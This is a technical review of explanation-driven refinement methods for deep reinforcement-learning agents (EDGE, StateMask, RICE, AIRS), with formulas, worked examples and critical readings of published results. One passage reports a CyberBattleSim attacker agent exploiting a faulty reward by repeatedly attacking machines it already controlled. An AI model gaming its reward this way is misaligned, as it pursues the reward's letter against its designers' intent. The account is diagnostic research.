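# Automated policy refinement driven by explanations in deep reinforcement learning

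## How explanations can drive the revision of a trained agent

Automated policy refinement driven by explanations improves a reinforcement-learning agent after its training has ended. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, which lets the agent handle hard tasks but makes its choices difficult to inspect. The refinement method computes which moments of the agent's behaviour decided the outcome, then uses the result to correct or retrain the agent, without a person marking the mistakes.

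Developers need such methods when an agent stops improving. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical case, in which training stalls while the agent still makes common mistakes or falls short of its goal. Starting again with a different algorithm is expensive. AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II, trained for more than a month on specialised chips, and retraining an agent of that class can cost millions of dollars. A cheaper option is to lower the learning rate and continue training. In a simulated network-defence task, this moved the agent's average score from −23.64 to −23.58, a change much smaller than the variation between runs. *RICE* calls such gains marginal across its tasks, which is somewhat harsh given that the score on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, rose from −5.79 to −3.04. Still, this procedure doesn't identify the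 decisions that reduced the agent's reward, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether more training will help.

### The vocabulary, in one round of Pong

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Pong, a two-dimensional table-tennis video game, as its running example. The agent moves the right-hand paddle, and a fixed, rule-based opponent moves the left. A round ends when either player misses the ball, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the opponent missed and 0 if the agent did.

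The *state* s is the situation at one time step, here the positions of the ball and the paddles. The *action* a is the agent's response: up, down or no movement. The *policy* π(a|s) is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. One round is an *episode*, and the sequence of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, with a reward that arrives t steps later multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The average return over all the ways an episode can go is the expected return,

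η(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ],

where R(s_t, a_t) is the reward at step t. Training aims at the policy with the highest η(π).

Three more quantities measure how good a state or an action is. The *value* V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π. The *action-value* Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between these two, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

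If we ignore discounting, a state's value in this version of Pong is the probability of winning the round from that state. Suppose the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle. Moving up wins the round 80 per cent of the time, moving down always loses it, and the policy moves up with probability 0.75 and down otherwise. The value of the state is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the advantage of moving up is 0.2 and that of moving down is −0.6. When the ball is moving towards the opponent, the paddle has time to come back from anywhere, so every action leads to much the same chance of winning and every advantage is close to zero.

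The agent starts with none of these numbers. A lost round ends in a 0, which applies equally to the fatal move and the dozens of harmless moves before it.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the training algorithm behind most of the work below, deals with this by estimation. It runs in rounds. The agent plays a batch of steps with its current policy π_old, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action it took, with the help of a second network that predicts V. It then changes the policy so that actions with a positive estimated advantage become more likely and the others less so. Writing r for the ratio π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s), PPO maximises the average of

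min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" forces r into the stated range. With ε = 0.2, the setting in StateMask, an action with a positive advantage brings no further benefit once its probability has grown by a fifth, so one lucky batch cannot drag the policy far from where it was. That caution keeps training stable. It is less helpful for an agent that has got stuck, because PPO learns only from actions the agent actually tries, and a policy that has settled into a habit seldom tries anything else. The RICE authors blame the small gains from continued PPO training on exactly this kind of local optimum: every small change to the policy makes it worse, although a much better policy exists further off.

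### Four levels of explanation

A developer can inspect several parts of the system to find out what went wrong. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) sorts explanation methods into four levels.

- Feature-level methods pick out the parts of the agent's input that influenced an action. Greydanus and colleagues (2018) altered pixels in frames of Atari games and measured how the agent's policy changed.
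- State-level methods pick out the time steps of a trajectory that mattered most to the return. StateMask, which finds the steps where random actions do no harm and treats the rest as critical, is an example.
- Dataset-level methods look for the training examples that shaped the policy. Influence functions, for instance, estimate how a network's parameters would shift if one example counted for more or dropped out.
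- Model-level methods make the policy itself readable, for example by building it as a decision tree.

This four-level scheme is one of several. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides the field by whether a method explains the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, finds no consensus on how to classify them, and proposes three targets of explanation: the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, and a single action. The four-level scheme is convenient here mainly because it separates step-level explanation, which most refinement methods use, from everything else.

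Guo, Wu and colleagues argue in *EDGE*, the 2021 paper that opened this line of work, that feature-level explanations account for individual actions but don't show how the final reward depends on what happened during the episode. A heat map over the screen can show that the agent moved up because of the ball, but not whether moving up lost the round, which is what someone repairing the agent needs to know. Explanations that identify time steps also have a practical advantage, because a developer can restart the simulator at a chosen step and let the agent try something different. Pixels don't give the developer a comparable way to intervene. Influential training examples might, but only if the developer still has the training data, whereas EDGE needs only recorded states, actions and rewards.

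Several earlier methods used the agent's own value network to estimate the importance of each step. Cheng and colleagues object in the StateMask paper that this network tends to give similar values to consecutive states, so no step stands out. A developer may also have no access to the network.

On Pong, the dedicated methods select the steps that a human would. Guo and colleagues found that EDGE gave the highest scores in a won round to the moments when the agent hits the ball, and in a lost round to the last few steps, when it misses. StateMask likewise ranks frames highest when the ball is approaching the agent's paddle and lowest when the ball is flying away.

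A critical state is one where the action matters, and the won round shows that the agent may well have acted correctly in it. RICE acknowledges that if the agent already takes the best action in a critical state, further practice there teaches it little.

### Correction by people

People looked for an agent's harmful decisions themselves before anyone automated the search. Van Waveren and colleagues (2022) used human feedback on an agent's failures. As Cheng and colleagues summarise the procedure in their survey, when the agent fails, a person, who need not be an expert, says what it should have done instead and which action to forbid. The agent then retrains with the person's action at those steps. Cheng and colleagues object that people have to find the critical steps and write the rules for alternative actions, that this is hard when there are many possible actions, and that the retraining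 is ad hoc and slow. These complaints are reasonable, but the survey is not a neutral source, because its co-author Xing is also an author of EDGE, StateMask and RICE.

A later method reduces the labour considerably. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, built a system called ICoPro for cases where both the reward function and the human advice are somewhat wrong. It cycles through three phases:

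1. The agent plays, and a labeller looks at short segments of its play. In each segment the labeller may choose one state and name a better action, or leave the segment alone.
2. The agent's Q-network trains on all the corrections so far, using a margin loss. For a state s with corrective action a_L, the loss is max_a [Q(s, a) + l(a_L, a)] − Q(s, a_L), where l is 0 for the labeller's action and a fixed margin C for every other. The loss reaches zero only when the labeller's action scores at least C above all the alternatives.
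3. Ordinary reinforcement learning resumes on the imperfect reward, with the margin loss still in force. This spreads the effect of the corrections to neighbouring states. For states without a label, a recent copy of the network supplies a provisional one.

Labels covered at most 1 per cent of the steps. ICoPro scored 61.5 in the Atari game Boxing with the larger of two label budgets, compared with 66.1 for the labeller. Plain imitation of the same labels scored 21.4, and Rainbow, a standard algorithm that learned from the reward alone, scored 2.0.

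That labeller was a program, as in most of the experiments. It was an agent trained earlier, and it corrected the learner at the step where its preferred move had the largest advantage over the learner's, according to its own action-values. This stand-in for a human therefore already detected serious mistakes automatically, but it required another trained agent to act as teacher. Jiang and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which people supplied 500 labels each for Pong and a highway-driving task. The resulting Pong agent scored 7.83, compared with −11.26 for imitation of the same labels. The driving agent crashed in 22 per cent of episodes, compared with 41 per cent for imitation.

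A human correction shows where the agent went wrong and what it should have done. In automated refinement, a step-level explanation shows only where the agent went wrong, so the agent has to find the better action by trying alternatives and observing the reward, usually in a simulator. This removes the human labour, but also a safeguard against a poorly specified reward function. The people in the ICoPro study could push the agent towards behaviour that the reward function did not describe. Their Pong agent learned to hit the ball with more of the paddle, as a human player would, whereas the scripted labeller preferred the corner. An automated method can only raise the return as the reward function defines it, so if that function is wrong, refinement will train the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

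### The five automated methods

In their survey, Cheng and colleagues list five works under automated refinement. EDGE (2021) replays lost games with random actions at the critical steps. When those actions turn a loss into a win, it stores them in a look-up table that the agent consults in later games. AIRS (2023) trains a neural network on recorded trajectories to estimate how much each state contributed to the final reward, then resumes training from the critical states. StateMask (2023) learns where a second network can replace the agent's actions with random ones without lowering its performance, and retrains the agent from the critical states, where it cannot. RICE (2024) mixes those critical states with the ordinary starting states and rewards the agent for exploring from them. Liu and Zhu's framework (2025) identifies the agent's mistakes and learns how to use explanations of them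 to reshape the reward and constrain the policy.

### Testing whether the critical steps are critical

All of this depends on the explanation being right about which steps mattered. The usual test is to disturb those steps and see what happens to the reward. In the StateMask version, Cheng and colleagues take a recorded trajectory of L steps and let the explanation method rank them. From the top-ranked steps (the best 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, in separate trials) they extract the longest unbroken run, of length l. They replay the original actions up to the start of that run, substitute random actions for l steps, and then hand control back to the agent until the episode ends. The absolute change in reward is d, and the largest change possible in that environment is d_max. The fidelity score is

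log(d/d_max) − log(l/L).

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and randomising 10 of them removes half the possible reward. The score is log 0.5 − log 0.1 = log 5, or about 1.61 with natural logarithms. If the same loss had required 40 random steps, the score would be log 1.25, about 0.22. A score of zero means the share of reward lost equals the share of steps randomised. The maximum score depends on the share of steps randomised. With 10 steps in 100, it is log 10, about 2.30, which an explanation reaches only if randomising those steps removes all the possible reward.

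Papers compute this score differently, which matters when comparing them. EDGE originally defined it as log(l/L) − log(d/d_max), so that lower was better, and the example above would have scored −1.61. StateMask reversed the sign to make the score easier to read, and RICE does the same. RICE also chooses its steps differently, by sliding a window of fixed width along the trajectory and keeping the position with the highest average importance, and it takes d as an average change in reward. The averaging helps in a game like Pong, where a single replay of a round either flips the result or leaves it unchanged. If the result is unchanged, d is zero and the logarithm has no finite value.

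A high fidelity score means that taking random actions at the chosen steps greatly reduces the agent's performance. Refinement needs steps where a different action would improve performance. These may not be the same steps, especially if the agent already acts well at its critical moments. The survey therefore also includes a more direct test, which runs the same refinement procedure with critical steps from different explanation methods and compares the resulting agents.

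## EDGE: a table of replacement actions for lost games

EDGE works from recordings of a trained agent. Guo and colleagues let the agent play thousands of episodes and record the states, actions and final result of each. They then fit a second model to these recordings, which predicts how an episode ends and has one weight for each time step. These weights are the explanation, and the repair starts from the steps with the largest weights.

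The main experiments use Pong and two contests between humanoid robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick-And-Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. EDGE explains the Pong player, the runner and the kicker. Guo and colleagues fitted the model to 21,500 recorded rounds of Pong and more than 31,000 episodes of each robot game, all padded to 200 steps.

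### From a recording to a predicted result

A neural network first compresses the state and action at each step. The state is an 80-by-80-pixel image in Pong and a list of 380 numbers in the robot games. A recurrent network then turns each step into a short vector h, with four numbers in Pong and eight in the robot games. This network carries a memory from one step to the next, so h also reflects earlier steps. Another small network turns the last step's h into e, a summary of the whole episode. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which defends agents against hidden triggers, builds its model the same way.

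The next component is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Someone fitting a straight line to data fixes the form of the function in advance and adjusts two coefficients. With a Gaussian process, one assumes instead that similar inputs have similar outputs. Formally, the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and a *kernel* gives the covariance between each pair of values. EDGE's kernel is, in its simplest form,

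k(x, x′) = exp(−½ ‖x − x′‖²).

Two identical inputs have a covariance of 1. The covariance falls to 0.61 at a distance of 1 and to 0.01 at a distance of 3, where knowing the value at one input barely helps predict the value at the other.

EDGE adds two such processes together,

f = α₁ f_step(h) + α₂ f_episode(e),

where α₁ and α₂ are learned. The first process relates similar steps to each other, and the second relates similar episodes. Every step of a recording now has a single number f, and the model predicts the return y as a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise:

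y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise.

Suppose an episode has three steps with f-values of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, and the weights are 0.1, 2.0 and 0.1. The predicted return is 0.05 + 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.83. Nearly all of it comes from the second step, which has the largest weight. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model has one list of weights for each result and converts the two weighted sums into probabilities.

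Fitting this model directly would be impractical. The Pong recordings contain 4.3 million steps, and a covariance matrix for all of them would have about 18 trillion entries. Guo and colleagues therefore represent the process by its values u at a small set of learned reference inputs, called inducing points: 100 for Pong and 600 for each robot game. They choose the parameters to maximise

E_q[log p(y | f)] − KL[q(u) ‖ p(u)],

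where p(u) is the distribution assumed before fitting and q the one estimated from the recordings. The first term grows as the predictions improve. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and it keeps the estimate near the starting assumption unless the data justify a change. A further penalty pushes the weights towards zero, so that fewer steps stand out.

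The fitted models predicted the result of unseen episodes with an accuracy of 99.9 per cent in Pong, 99.2 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 99.7 in Kick-And-Defend. A recurrent network with attention, a layer that learns how much each step should count, was nearly as accurate overall, at 99.9, 99.1 and 98.3. But Guo and colleagues found that EDGE's explanations had the best fidelity in all three games, ahead of those from attention and three other methods: Rationale Net, which learns to select steps; Rudder, which divides a predicted reward among them; and saliency, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to each step.

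### What a large weight means

A step with a large weight helps to predict the result, but a different action at that step might not have changed it. Guo and colleagues comment that the agent lost a round of Pong because it was out of position. EDGE scores the last few steps of the round highest, but the agent got out of position before them. By those last steps, the paddle may be too far from the ball for any action to help, in which case a search for a better action will fail however long it runs.

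The weights are also tied to step numbers, so step 60 has the same weight in every recording, although the ball may be at the paddle in one round and on the far side of the table in another. To adapt the explanation to a single episode, a developer can look for steps that the Gaussian process treats as highly correlated with the globally important ones. Guo and colleagues also tried using a small network to set the weights for each episode, but fidelity was slightly worse, and they kept the fixed weights for the repair.

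One of the two summed processes, f_episode, has the same value at every step of an episode, so it can improve the prediction without helping to locate the decisive step. High accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the weights are on the right steps.

### Searching for a winning action

The repair uses the explanation to narrow a random search:

1. Collect episodes that the agent lost, and find the critical steps in each.
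2. Replay a lost episode up to its critical steps. Take random actions at the top five consecutive critical steps, then let the agent finish the game.
3. Make ten such attempts for each lost episode. If an attempt ends in a win, store the random actions and the states in which they occurred in a look-up table.
4. In later games, check whether the current state is in the table. If it is, take the stored action. Otherwise, follow the original policy.

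The policy network's weights never change. Guo and colleagues tried to transfer the table into the network by training it to imitate the stored actions, but they report that this "barely works" because the network often lost what it had learned before. They suggest that adding intermediate rewards for correct actions at the important steps would be a more general repair, and leave that to future work.

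The chance of rescuing a lost game depends heavily on the number of random attempts. If one attempt in twenty rescues a particular game, the chance of at least one rescue in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 per cent for 10 attempts and 92 per cent for 50. If the rescue needs two such lucky actions in the same attempt, the chance per attempt falls to one in 400. The chance of at least one rescue is then about 2.5 per cent for 10 attempts and 12 per cent for 50. The robot games are even harder to search at random because each action is a list of 17 continuous numbers.

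Even a successful attempt doesn't show which actions helped, if any did. EDGE adds all five random actions to the table, although perhaps only one saved the game and another made things slightly worse. If the opponent or the agent behaves differently from one replay to the next, the new actions may not have caused the win.

### When a later state is close but not identical

A look-up table is useful only if the agent returns to the states in it. In games with continuous states, Guo and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the current state and a stored one, and treat the two as the same if the total is below 0.0001.

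Suppose a state has just two numbers and the table contains (0.50000, 0.20000). If the agent later reaches (0.50003, 0.20004), the total difference is 0.00007 and the agent takes the stored action. If it reaches (0.50100, 0.20000), the difference is 0.001 and the agent falls back on the policy that lost the game before, even though the situation is practically the same and the stored action would probably work. In the robot games, the threshold applies to the total difference across 380 numbers, so the average difference per number has to be below about 0.0000003.

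Guo and colleagues argue that such matches occur because games of the same agent tend to start from similar states and follow the same policy. They got similar results with thresholds ten times larger and ten times smaller. This suggests to me that most matches were almost exact repeats, since otherwise a looser threshold should have matched many more states.

### Results of the repair

Guo and colleagues measured the agent's win rate over 500 games before and after the repair, using three different random seeds. Their supplement adds results for 20 and 30 attempts per lost episode. The table gives the change in win rate in percentage points, with the standard error in brackets.

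| Game | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +2.75 (0.65) | +4.84 (1.91) | +0.80 (0.57) |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +2.91 (0.32) | +3.01 (0.34) | +2.79 (0.18) |
| Kick-And-Defend | +1.21 (0.13) | +4.02 (0.31) | +3.92 (0.65) |

These are small gains. With ten attempts, the repaired agent won about 14 more games in 500 at Pong, 15 more at You-Shall-Not-Pass and 6 more at Kick-And-Defend.

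More searching did not reliably help, and in Pong the gain nearly disappeared at 30 attempts. Guo and colleagues explain that the same state can occur both in games the agent would lose and in games it would win. With a larger table, the agent wins more of the games it would have lost but also loses more of the games it would have won. A developer therefore has to find a good table size by trial and error.

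They also tested a more cautious rule for Pong, in which the agent takes the stored action only with probability P. To set P, they ran the unrepaired agent for 500 games and counted the losses in which it had met a stored state. There were 70, so they set P to 0.14. With this rule, the repair based on Rationale Net's explanations lowered the agent's win rate by 1.77 percentage points instead of 3.66, but EDGE's gain also shrank, from 2.75 points to 1.28. The unrepaired agent lost at least 14 per cent of its games after passing through states in the table, and the full repair raised its win rate by less than three points.

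EDGE's lead over the other explanation methods is clear in only one game. In You-Shall-Not-Pass with ten attempts, it beat all four alternatives with p-values below 0.01. In Pong, Rudder's explanations gave +1.89, and the p-value for EDGE's advantage was 0.29. In Kick-And-Defend, Rationale Net matched EDGE at +1.21. With 30 attempts in Pong, Rudder led EDGE by +3.28 to +0.80. None of these comparisons used randomly chosen steps.

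The Pong results are also inconsistent. Guo and colleagues say that the saliency-based search found no winning actions, so its table was empty and its effect was zero. Yet they report changes of −1.13, −1.91 and −2.38 points for it. Either the remark is out of date, or these figures come from testing the same unrepaired agent twice, in which case chance alone produced changes almost as large as EDGE's gain with ten attempts.

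A later test by an overlapping group of researchers was less favourable. In the supplement to the StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues applied the look-up-table repair to the two robot games, using agents from the same public collection. With EDGE's explanations, the win rate changed by 0.00 points in both games in all three repetitions. An exact zero would be expected if the table was empty or the agent never met a stored state again, but Cheng and colleagues don't report which happened. They blame the table's rigidity and the repair's dependence on the table's quality.

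The same explanations were far more effective at making an agent lose than at helping it win. Guo and colleagues identified 30 step numbers that were often critical in won games and forced random actions at those steps in new games. The win rate fell by 65 percentage points in Pong, 35 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 43 in Kick-And-Defend. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack disturbed 30 steps and the repair only five. The attack is also easier, since almost any bad action will work, whereas the repair has to find a good action and then meet the same state again.

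### Hiding the opponent

The second remedy in the EDGE paper doesn't require a search for better actions. It is applied to a runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass that faces an adversarial blocker trained to defeat it. The blocker deliberately falls to the ground, and seeing this somehow makes the runner fall too.

Guo and colleagues compared EDGE's explanations of won and lost games. In the lost games, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps where the blocker behaved strangely. The blocker behaved similarly in the won games, but EDGE gave those steps less weight. They inferred that the runner might do better if it could not see the blocker then, so they removed the blocker from the runner's observations at the critical steps of the lost games.

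The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points (standard error 3.0) when EDGE chose the steps, compared with 25.4 for Rationale Net, 25.1 for attention, 12.7 for saliency and 8.5 for Rudder. EDGE's advantage over each method had a p-value below 0.01, which makes this the paper's strongest evidence that a better explanation leads to a better remedy.

The remedy is narrow, however, because it worked against one kind of opponent in one game and depends on knowing which of the runner's inputs describe the opponent. A runner would presumably need to see an ordinary blocker that stands in its way. The procedure was also less automatic than the look-up table, because the researchers themselves studied the highlighted steps and came up with the idea of hiding the blocker.

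### Long episodes and missing recordings

EDGE's explanations seem to get worse in more complicated games. Cheng and colleagues found that its fidelity was well below StateMask's in StarCraft II and in DouDizhu, a three-player card game, and attribute this to long trajectories. Length may not be the only cause, since Guo and colleagues had warned that games with more players would need a higher-capacity model. Cheng and colleagues also object that EDGE needs a new model for every trajectory, but this is hard to reconcile with the original method, which fits one model to all the recordings and reads one set of weights from it.

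The dependence on recordings is a more basic limit. Cheng and colleagues point out in their survey that the quality of the explanations depends on the trajectories collected beforehand, and that the method has little basis for judging states the agent never visited. A repair can lead the agent into such states, since a stored action takes it off its usual path. To explain the repaired agent properly, a developer would have to record new games and fit the model again. For Pong, Guo and colleagues report 100 passes through the data at about seven minutes each, or roughly twelve hours of training.

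## AIRS: scoring the steps of an agent in security applications

EDGE attaches its weights to step numbers, so they are of limited use to a developer who wants to know why an agent failed on one occasion. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed *AIRS* to explain single episodes, which they think developers of security software need. One of their examples is an agent that edits malicious Android software until a detector no longer recognises it. A list of edits that usually matter won't show why the agent failed on one sample, and neither will a feature-level explanation of a single edit. They also wanted explanations that are quick to compute and don't change each time someone retrains the explanation model.

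Yu and colleagues tested the method on agents for four tasks. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, a car has to reach its destination without hitting obstacles. In malware editing, the agent adds, removes and reroutes function calls. In selfish mining, a cryptocurrency miner hides newly mined blocks and decides when to publish them to displace other miners' blocks. In CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of network intrusions, an attacker moves from computer to computer until it controls the network. The computers form a chain in one version of this task and are connected randomly in the other. Episodes last about 15 steps in mining, 100 in the network task, 500 in malware editing and 1,000 in driving. All four are single-agent problems, and the researchers say the method doesn't extend to games such as Go.

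### A weight that depends on the state

AIRS needs only the recorded states and the total reward of each episode. It doesn't use the agent's network or its value estimates. Yu and colleagues begin with a simple linear model,

y = θ₀ g(s₀) + θ₁ g(s₁) + … + θ_T g(s_T) + b,

where y is the predicted return, g condenses a state into one number, θ_t is the weight of step t and b is a constant. Like EDGE, such a model learns one list of weights for all episodes. It also ignores the order of events. AIRS therefore processes each episode as follows:

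1. As in EDGE, a recurrent network reads the episode in order and turns each state s_t into a vector x_t.
2. A small network g turns x_t into a single number.
3. Another small network, θ, turns the same x_t into a weight.

The predicted return becomes

y = θ(x₀) g(x₀) + … + θ(x_T) g(x_T) + b.

All three networks train together. Their loss is the mean squared error of the predicted return plus a stability penalty,

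λ ‖∇f(X) − θ(X)ᵀ J_g(X)‖,

where X is the whole sequence of vectors, f(X) the predicted return, J_g the matrix of derivatives of g, and λ is set to 10⁻⁶. The gradient of f has two parts. One comes from changes in g while the weights stay fixed, and the other from changes in the weights. The formula subtracts the fixed-weight part, so the penalty falls on weights that change sharply between similar episodes.

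To explain an episode, AIRS first filters its steps. Yu and colleagues compute the filter after training by measuring how strongly the state at each step number correlates with the return across the recordings. The filter keeps the unbroken stretch of steps, half as long as the episode, with the highest correlation. AIRS scores each step t in this stretch by the absolute value |θ(x_t)| and gives every other step a score of zero.

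Suppose an episode has four steps and the filter keeps steps 2 and 3. With b = 0, the networks might produce these numbers:

| Step | θ | g | θ × g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −2.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The predicted return is 3.0, and step 2 alone accounts for it. Yet AIRS ranks step 3 highest, because it scores the weight and leaves out g. This choice is defensible, since a one-unit change in g at step 3 would change the prediction by 2.0, more than at any other step. But g has no natural unit. The networks could make θ ten times larger and g ten times smaller for one kind of state without changing any prediction, and that kind of state would then look ten times as important. The stability penalty discourages such abrupt changes but doesn't rule them out. The absolute value also hides whether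 a step helped or harmed the agent.

### One episode or all of them

An explanation is *local* if it applies to a single episode and *global* if it describes the agent's behaviour in general. If the car meets a barrier at step 400 in one drive and step 700 in another, EDGE's main weights for step 400 are the same in both. AIRS computes its weights from the states, so it can pick out step 400 in the first drive and step 700 in the second.

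The filter makes AIRS less local because it keeps the same range of step numbers in every episode. If it keeps steps 300 to 799 of a 1,000-step drive, for example, a fatal mistake at step 100 always scores zero. When Yu and colleagues removed the filter, AIRS's fidelity dropped quickly in both tasks they examined, mining and driving. A very narrow filter also gave poor results in mining, which shows that correlation alone doesn't find the right step.

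The AIRS experiments do not show whether AIRS does better than EDGE, because EDGE is not among the baselines. The closest baseline applies a linear regression, with the same weights for every episode, to the output of a recurrent network.

### Fidelity, stability and speed

Yu and colleagues compared AIRS with seven methods: the regression, an attention layer, three versions of saliency, and Highlights and Trust, which both assess a state using the agent's own value estimates.

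AIRS measured fidelity with a ratio instead of the logarithmic score described earlier. It replaced the agent's action with a random one at the step the explanation ranked highest, then divided the resulting change in reward by the change from doing the same at a randomly chosen step. A ratio of 1 means the explanation is no better than chance. In driving and malware editing, where a single action rarely matters, it randomised consecutive steps covering 5 per cent of the episode.

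AIRS had the highest ratio in all four tasks and in both versions of the network task. In the random network, its ratio was only 1.066, and five of the seven baselines scored below 1. A random action at the step AIRS chose changed the reward by 1,539 on average, compared with 1,491 for Highlights and 1,444 for a step chosen by chance. AIRS's figure is only about 3 per cent above that of Highlights, though Yu and colleagues call it much higher than the alternatives. AIRS's margins were much larger in the chain network and in driving.

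The advantage also depends on randomising only a few steps. With 6 randomised steps in mining, or 30 per cent of the steps in driving, every method, including AIRS, fell below 1. Yu and colleagues suggest that a long run of random actions ends an episode early wherever it occurs. AIRS can therefore help a developer find a short decisive moment but not a long stretch of poor play.

The stability test compared each explanation model's scores across ten training runs with different random seeds. The linear regression's scores varied least, followed by those of AIRS, which varied slightly less than attention's. Highlights and Trust don't vary between runs because they involve no such training. Stability across similar episodes also matters. The penalty in AIRS's loss is meant to give such episodes similar explanations, but the test doesn't directly measure whether it does.

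Speed is a clearer strength of AIRS. The table gives the seconds needed to explain 500 episodes, including AIRS's training time. Exhaustive search replays each episode with a random action at one step, then replays it with a random action at the next step, and so on.

| Task | AIRS | Highlights | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish mining | 144 | 57 | 1,075 |
| Chain network | 194 | 390 | 7,690 |
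| Random network | 448 | 799 | 13,525 |
| Driving | 791 | 1,054 | 512,176 |
| Malware editing | 225 | 322 | 97,106 |

In driving, exhaustive search took almost six days, while AIRS took about 13 minutes. Once trained, AIRS needed about a twentieth of a second per episode. But exhaustive search directly measures the effect of a different action, whereas AIRS estimates a state's importance from what followed it in the recordings.

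### Two ways of repairing the agent

Yu and colleagues used the scores to repair two agents, using a different procedure for each. For the driving agent, they replayed recorded episodes, sampled the steps with the highest scores and put them into a dataset for retraining. They then tested the agent over 500 episodes. Its success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent and its average reward from 278.94 to 298.90, while its average penalty for collisions and traffic violations fell from 0.1 to zero.

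This is a large improvement, but the experiment doesn't show that the scores caused it. Yu and colleagues didn't compare their method with retraining the agent on randomly chosen steps, or with continuing its ordinary training for the same length of time. They report one result before retraining and one after, without a measure of variation between runs.

Cheng and colleagues describe the retraining differently. In both the 2024 RICE paper and the 2025 survey, they write that AIRS resets the environment to the critical states and resumes training from them. The AIRS paper mentions a dataset of important steps but no reset, and it doesn't specify how the agent learned from that dataset.

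The two accounts may be compatible, because the dataset could have been a list of starting points for new attempts. That would make sense for this agent, which had learned by PPO, a method that needs fresh actions. Imitating the recorded actions would only have reinforced the old behaviour, including its mistakes. Jiahao Yu, the lead author of AIRS, is also an author of RICE and the survey, so the later description may reflect what the researchers did. However, it adds to the published procedure and doesn't fit the second repair.

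That repair to the mining agent involved no retraining. A state in this task consists of three values: the length of the miner's private chain, the length of the public chain since they split, and the status of the split. Yu and colleagues took the five states that AIRS selected most often over many episodes. For each one, they ran the agent but made it take a random action other than its usual one whenever it reached that state. The average reward rose for two of the states, by 0.187 and 0.271, and fell for the other three, by 0.443, 0.240 and 0.064. When they made the change in both of the states where the reward had risen, the average reward rose by 0.301.

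So in three of the five states, the agent's usual action was better than a random alternative. AIRS had found states where the action mattered, but a separate trial was needed to find where the agent was acting badly. The gain is also hard to judge, because Yu and colleagues don't give the original reward or the variation between runs. They chose the two states after seeing which changes helped, so some of the improvement could be luck.

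This procedure resembles EDGE's look-up table but avoids two of its problems. Mining states recur exactly, so the agent doesn't need a near match to apply a stored correction. And because Yu and colleagues measured each change by its effect on the average reward, a correction that helped some episodes but harmed more would have failed the trial. The method will probably work less well with continuous actions, where, as they acknowledge, good replacements are hard to find at random.

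### Faults in the reward function

An explanation can also help people notice a faulty reward function. In one failed network intrusion, AIRS gave the highest score to a step partway through the episode, which surprised Yu and colleagues. They replayed the episode to that point, replaced one action with a random one and let the agent continue. The agent then took over the whole network.

In the original episode, the attacker kept attacking computers it already controlled. Yu and colleagues traced this to two faults in CyberBattleSim's reward function. The total reward did not account for time spent, and the attacker could earn rewards by launching attacks between computers it already owned. They corrected the faults separately and together, trained an agent under each version, and measured the attack success rate over 500 runs.

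| Reward function | Chain network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Time cost added | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| Reward for repeated attacks removed | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both corrections | 99.7% | 92.5% |

In the random network, almost all of the benefit came from the time penalty. Removing the other reward alone slightly lowered the success rate, which Yu and colleagues suggest may be because the agent then received rewards too rarely. Microsoft acknowledged both reports and labelled the changes as enhancements.

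This is AIRS's most convincing practical result because the diagnosis led to specific changes that anyone can test. The refinement wasn't automated, however, because people worked out what was wrong with the rewards after AIRS flagged a suspicious step.

### States missing from the recordings

In their survey, Cheng and colleagues make the same objection to AIRS as to EDGE, that it has little basis for judging states missing from its recordings. AIRS's networks still score such states, without any indication that the scores are guesses.

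Missing actions can make the model's scores misleading even in familiar states. Suppose the car meets the same barrier at step 400 in all 1,000 recordings and always steers round it. Differences in return then can't come from how the car handles the barrier, so nothing in the data would lead AIRS to give that step a high score, and the filter may discard it even though a random action there could cause a crash. In one successful drive, AIRS did score the steps near barriers highest, presumably because the car had hit barriers in other recordings.

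Rare failures are especially difficult for AIRS. If an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes on average, the chance that 1,000 recorded episodes contain no failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. AIRS would then have no example of the failure that the developer most wants to prevent. The driving agent was a much easier case because it failed in a fifth of its episodes.

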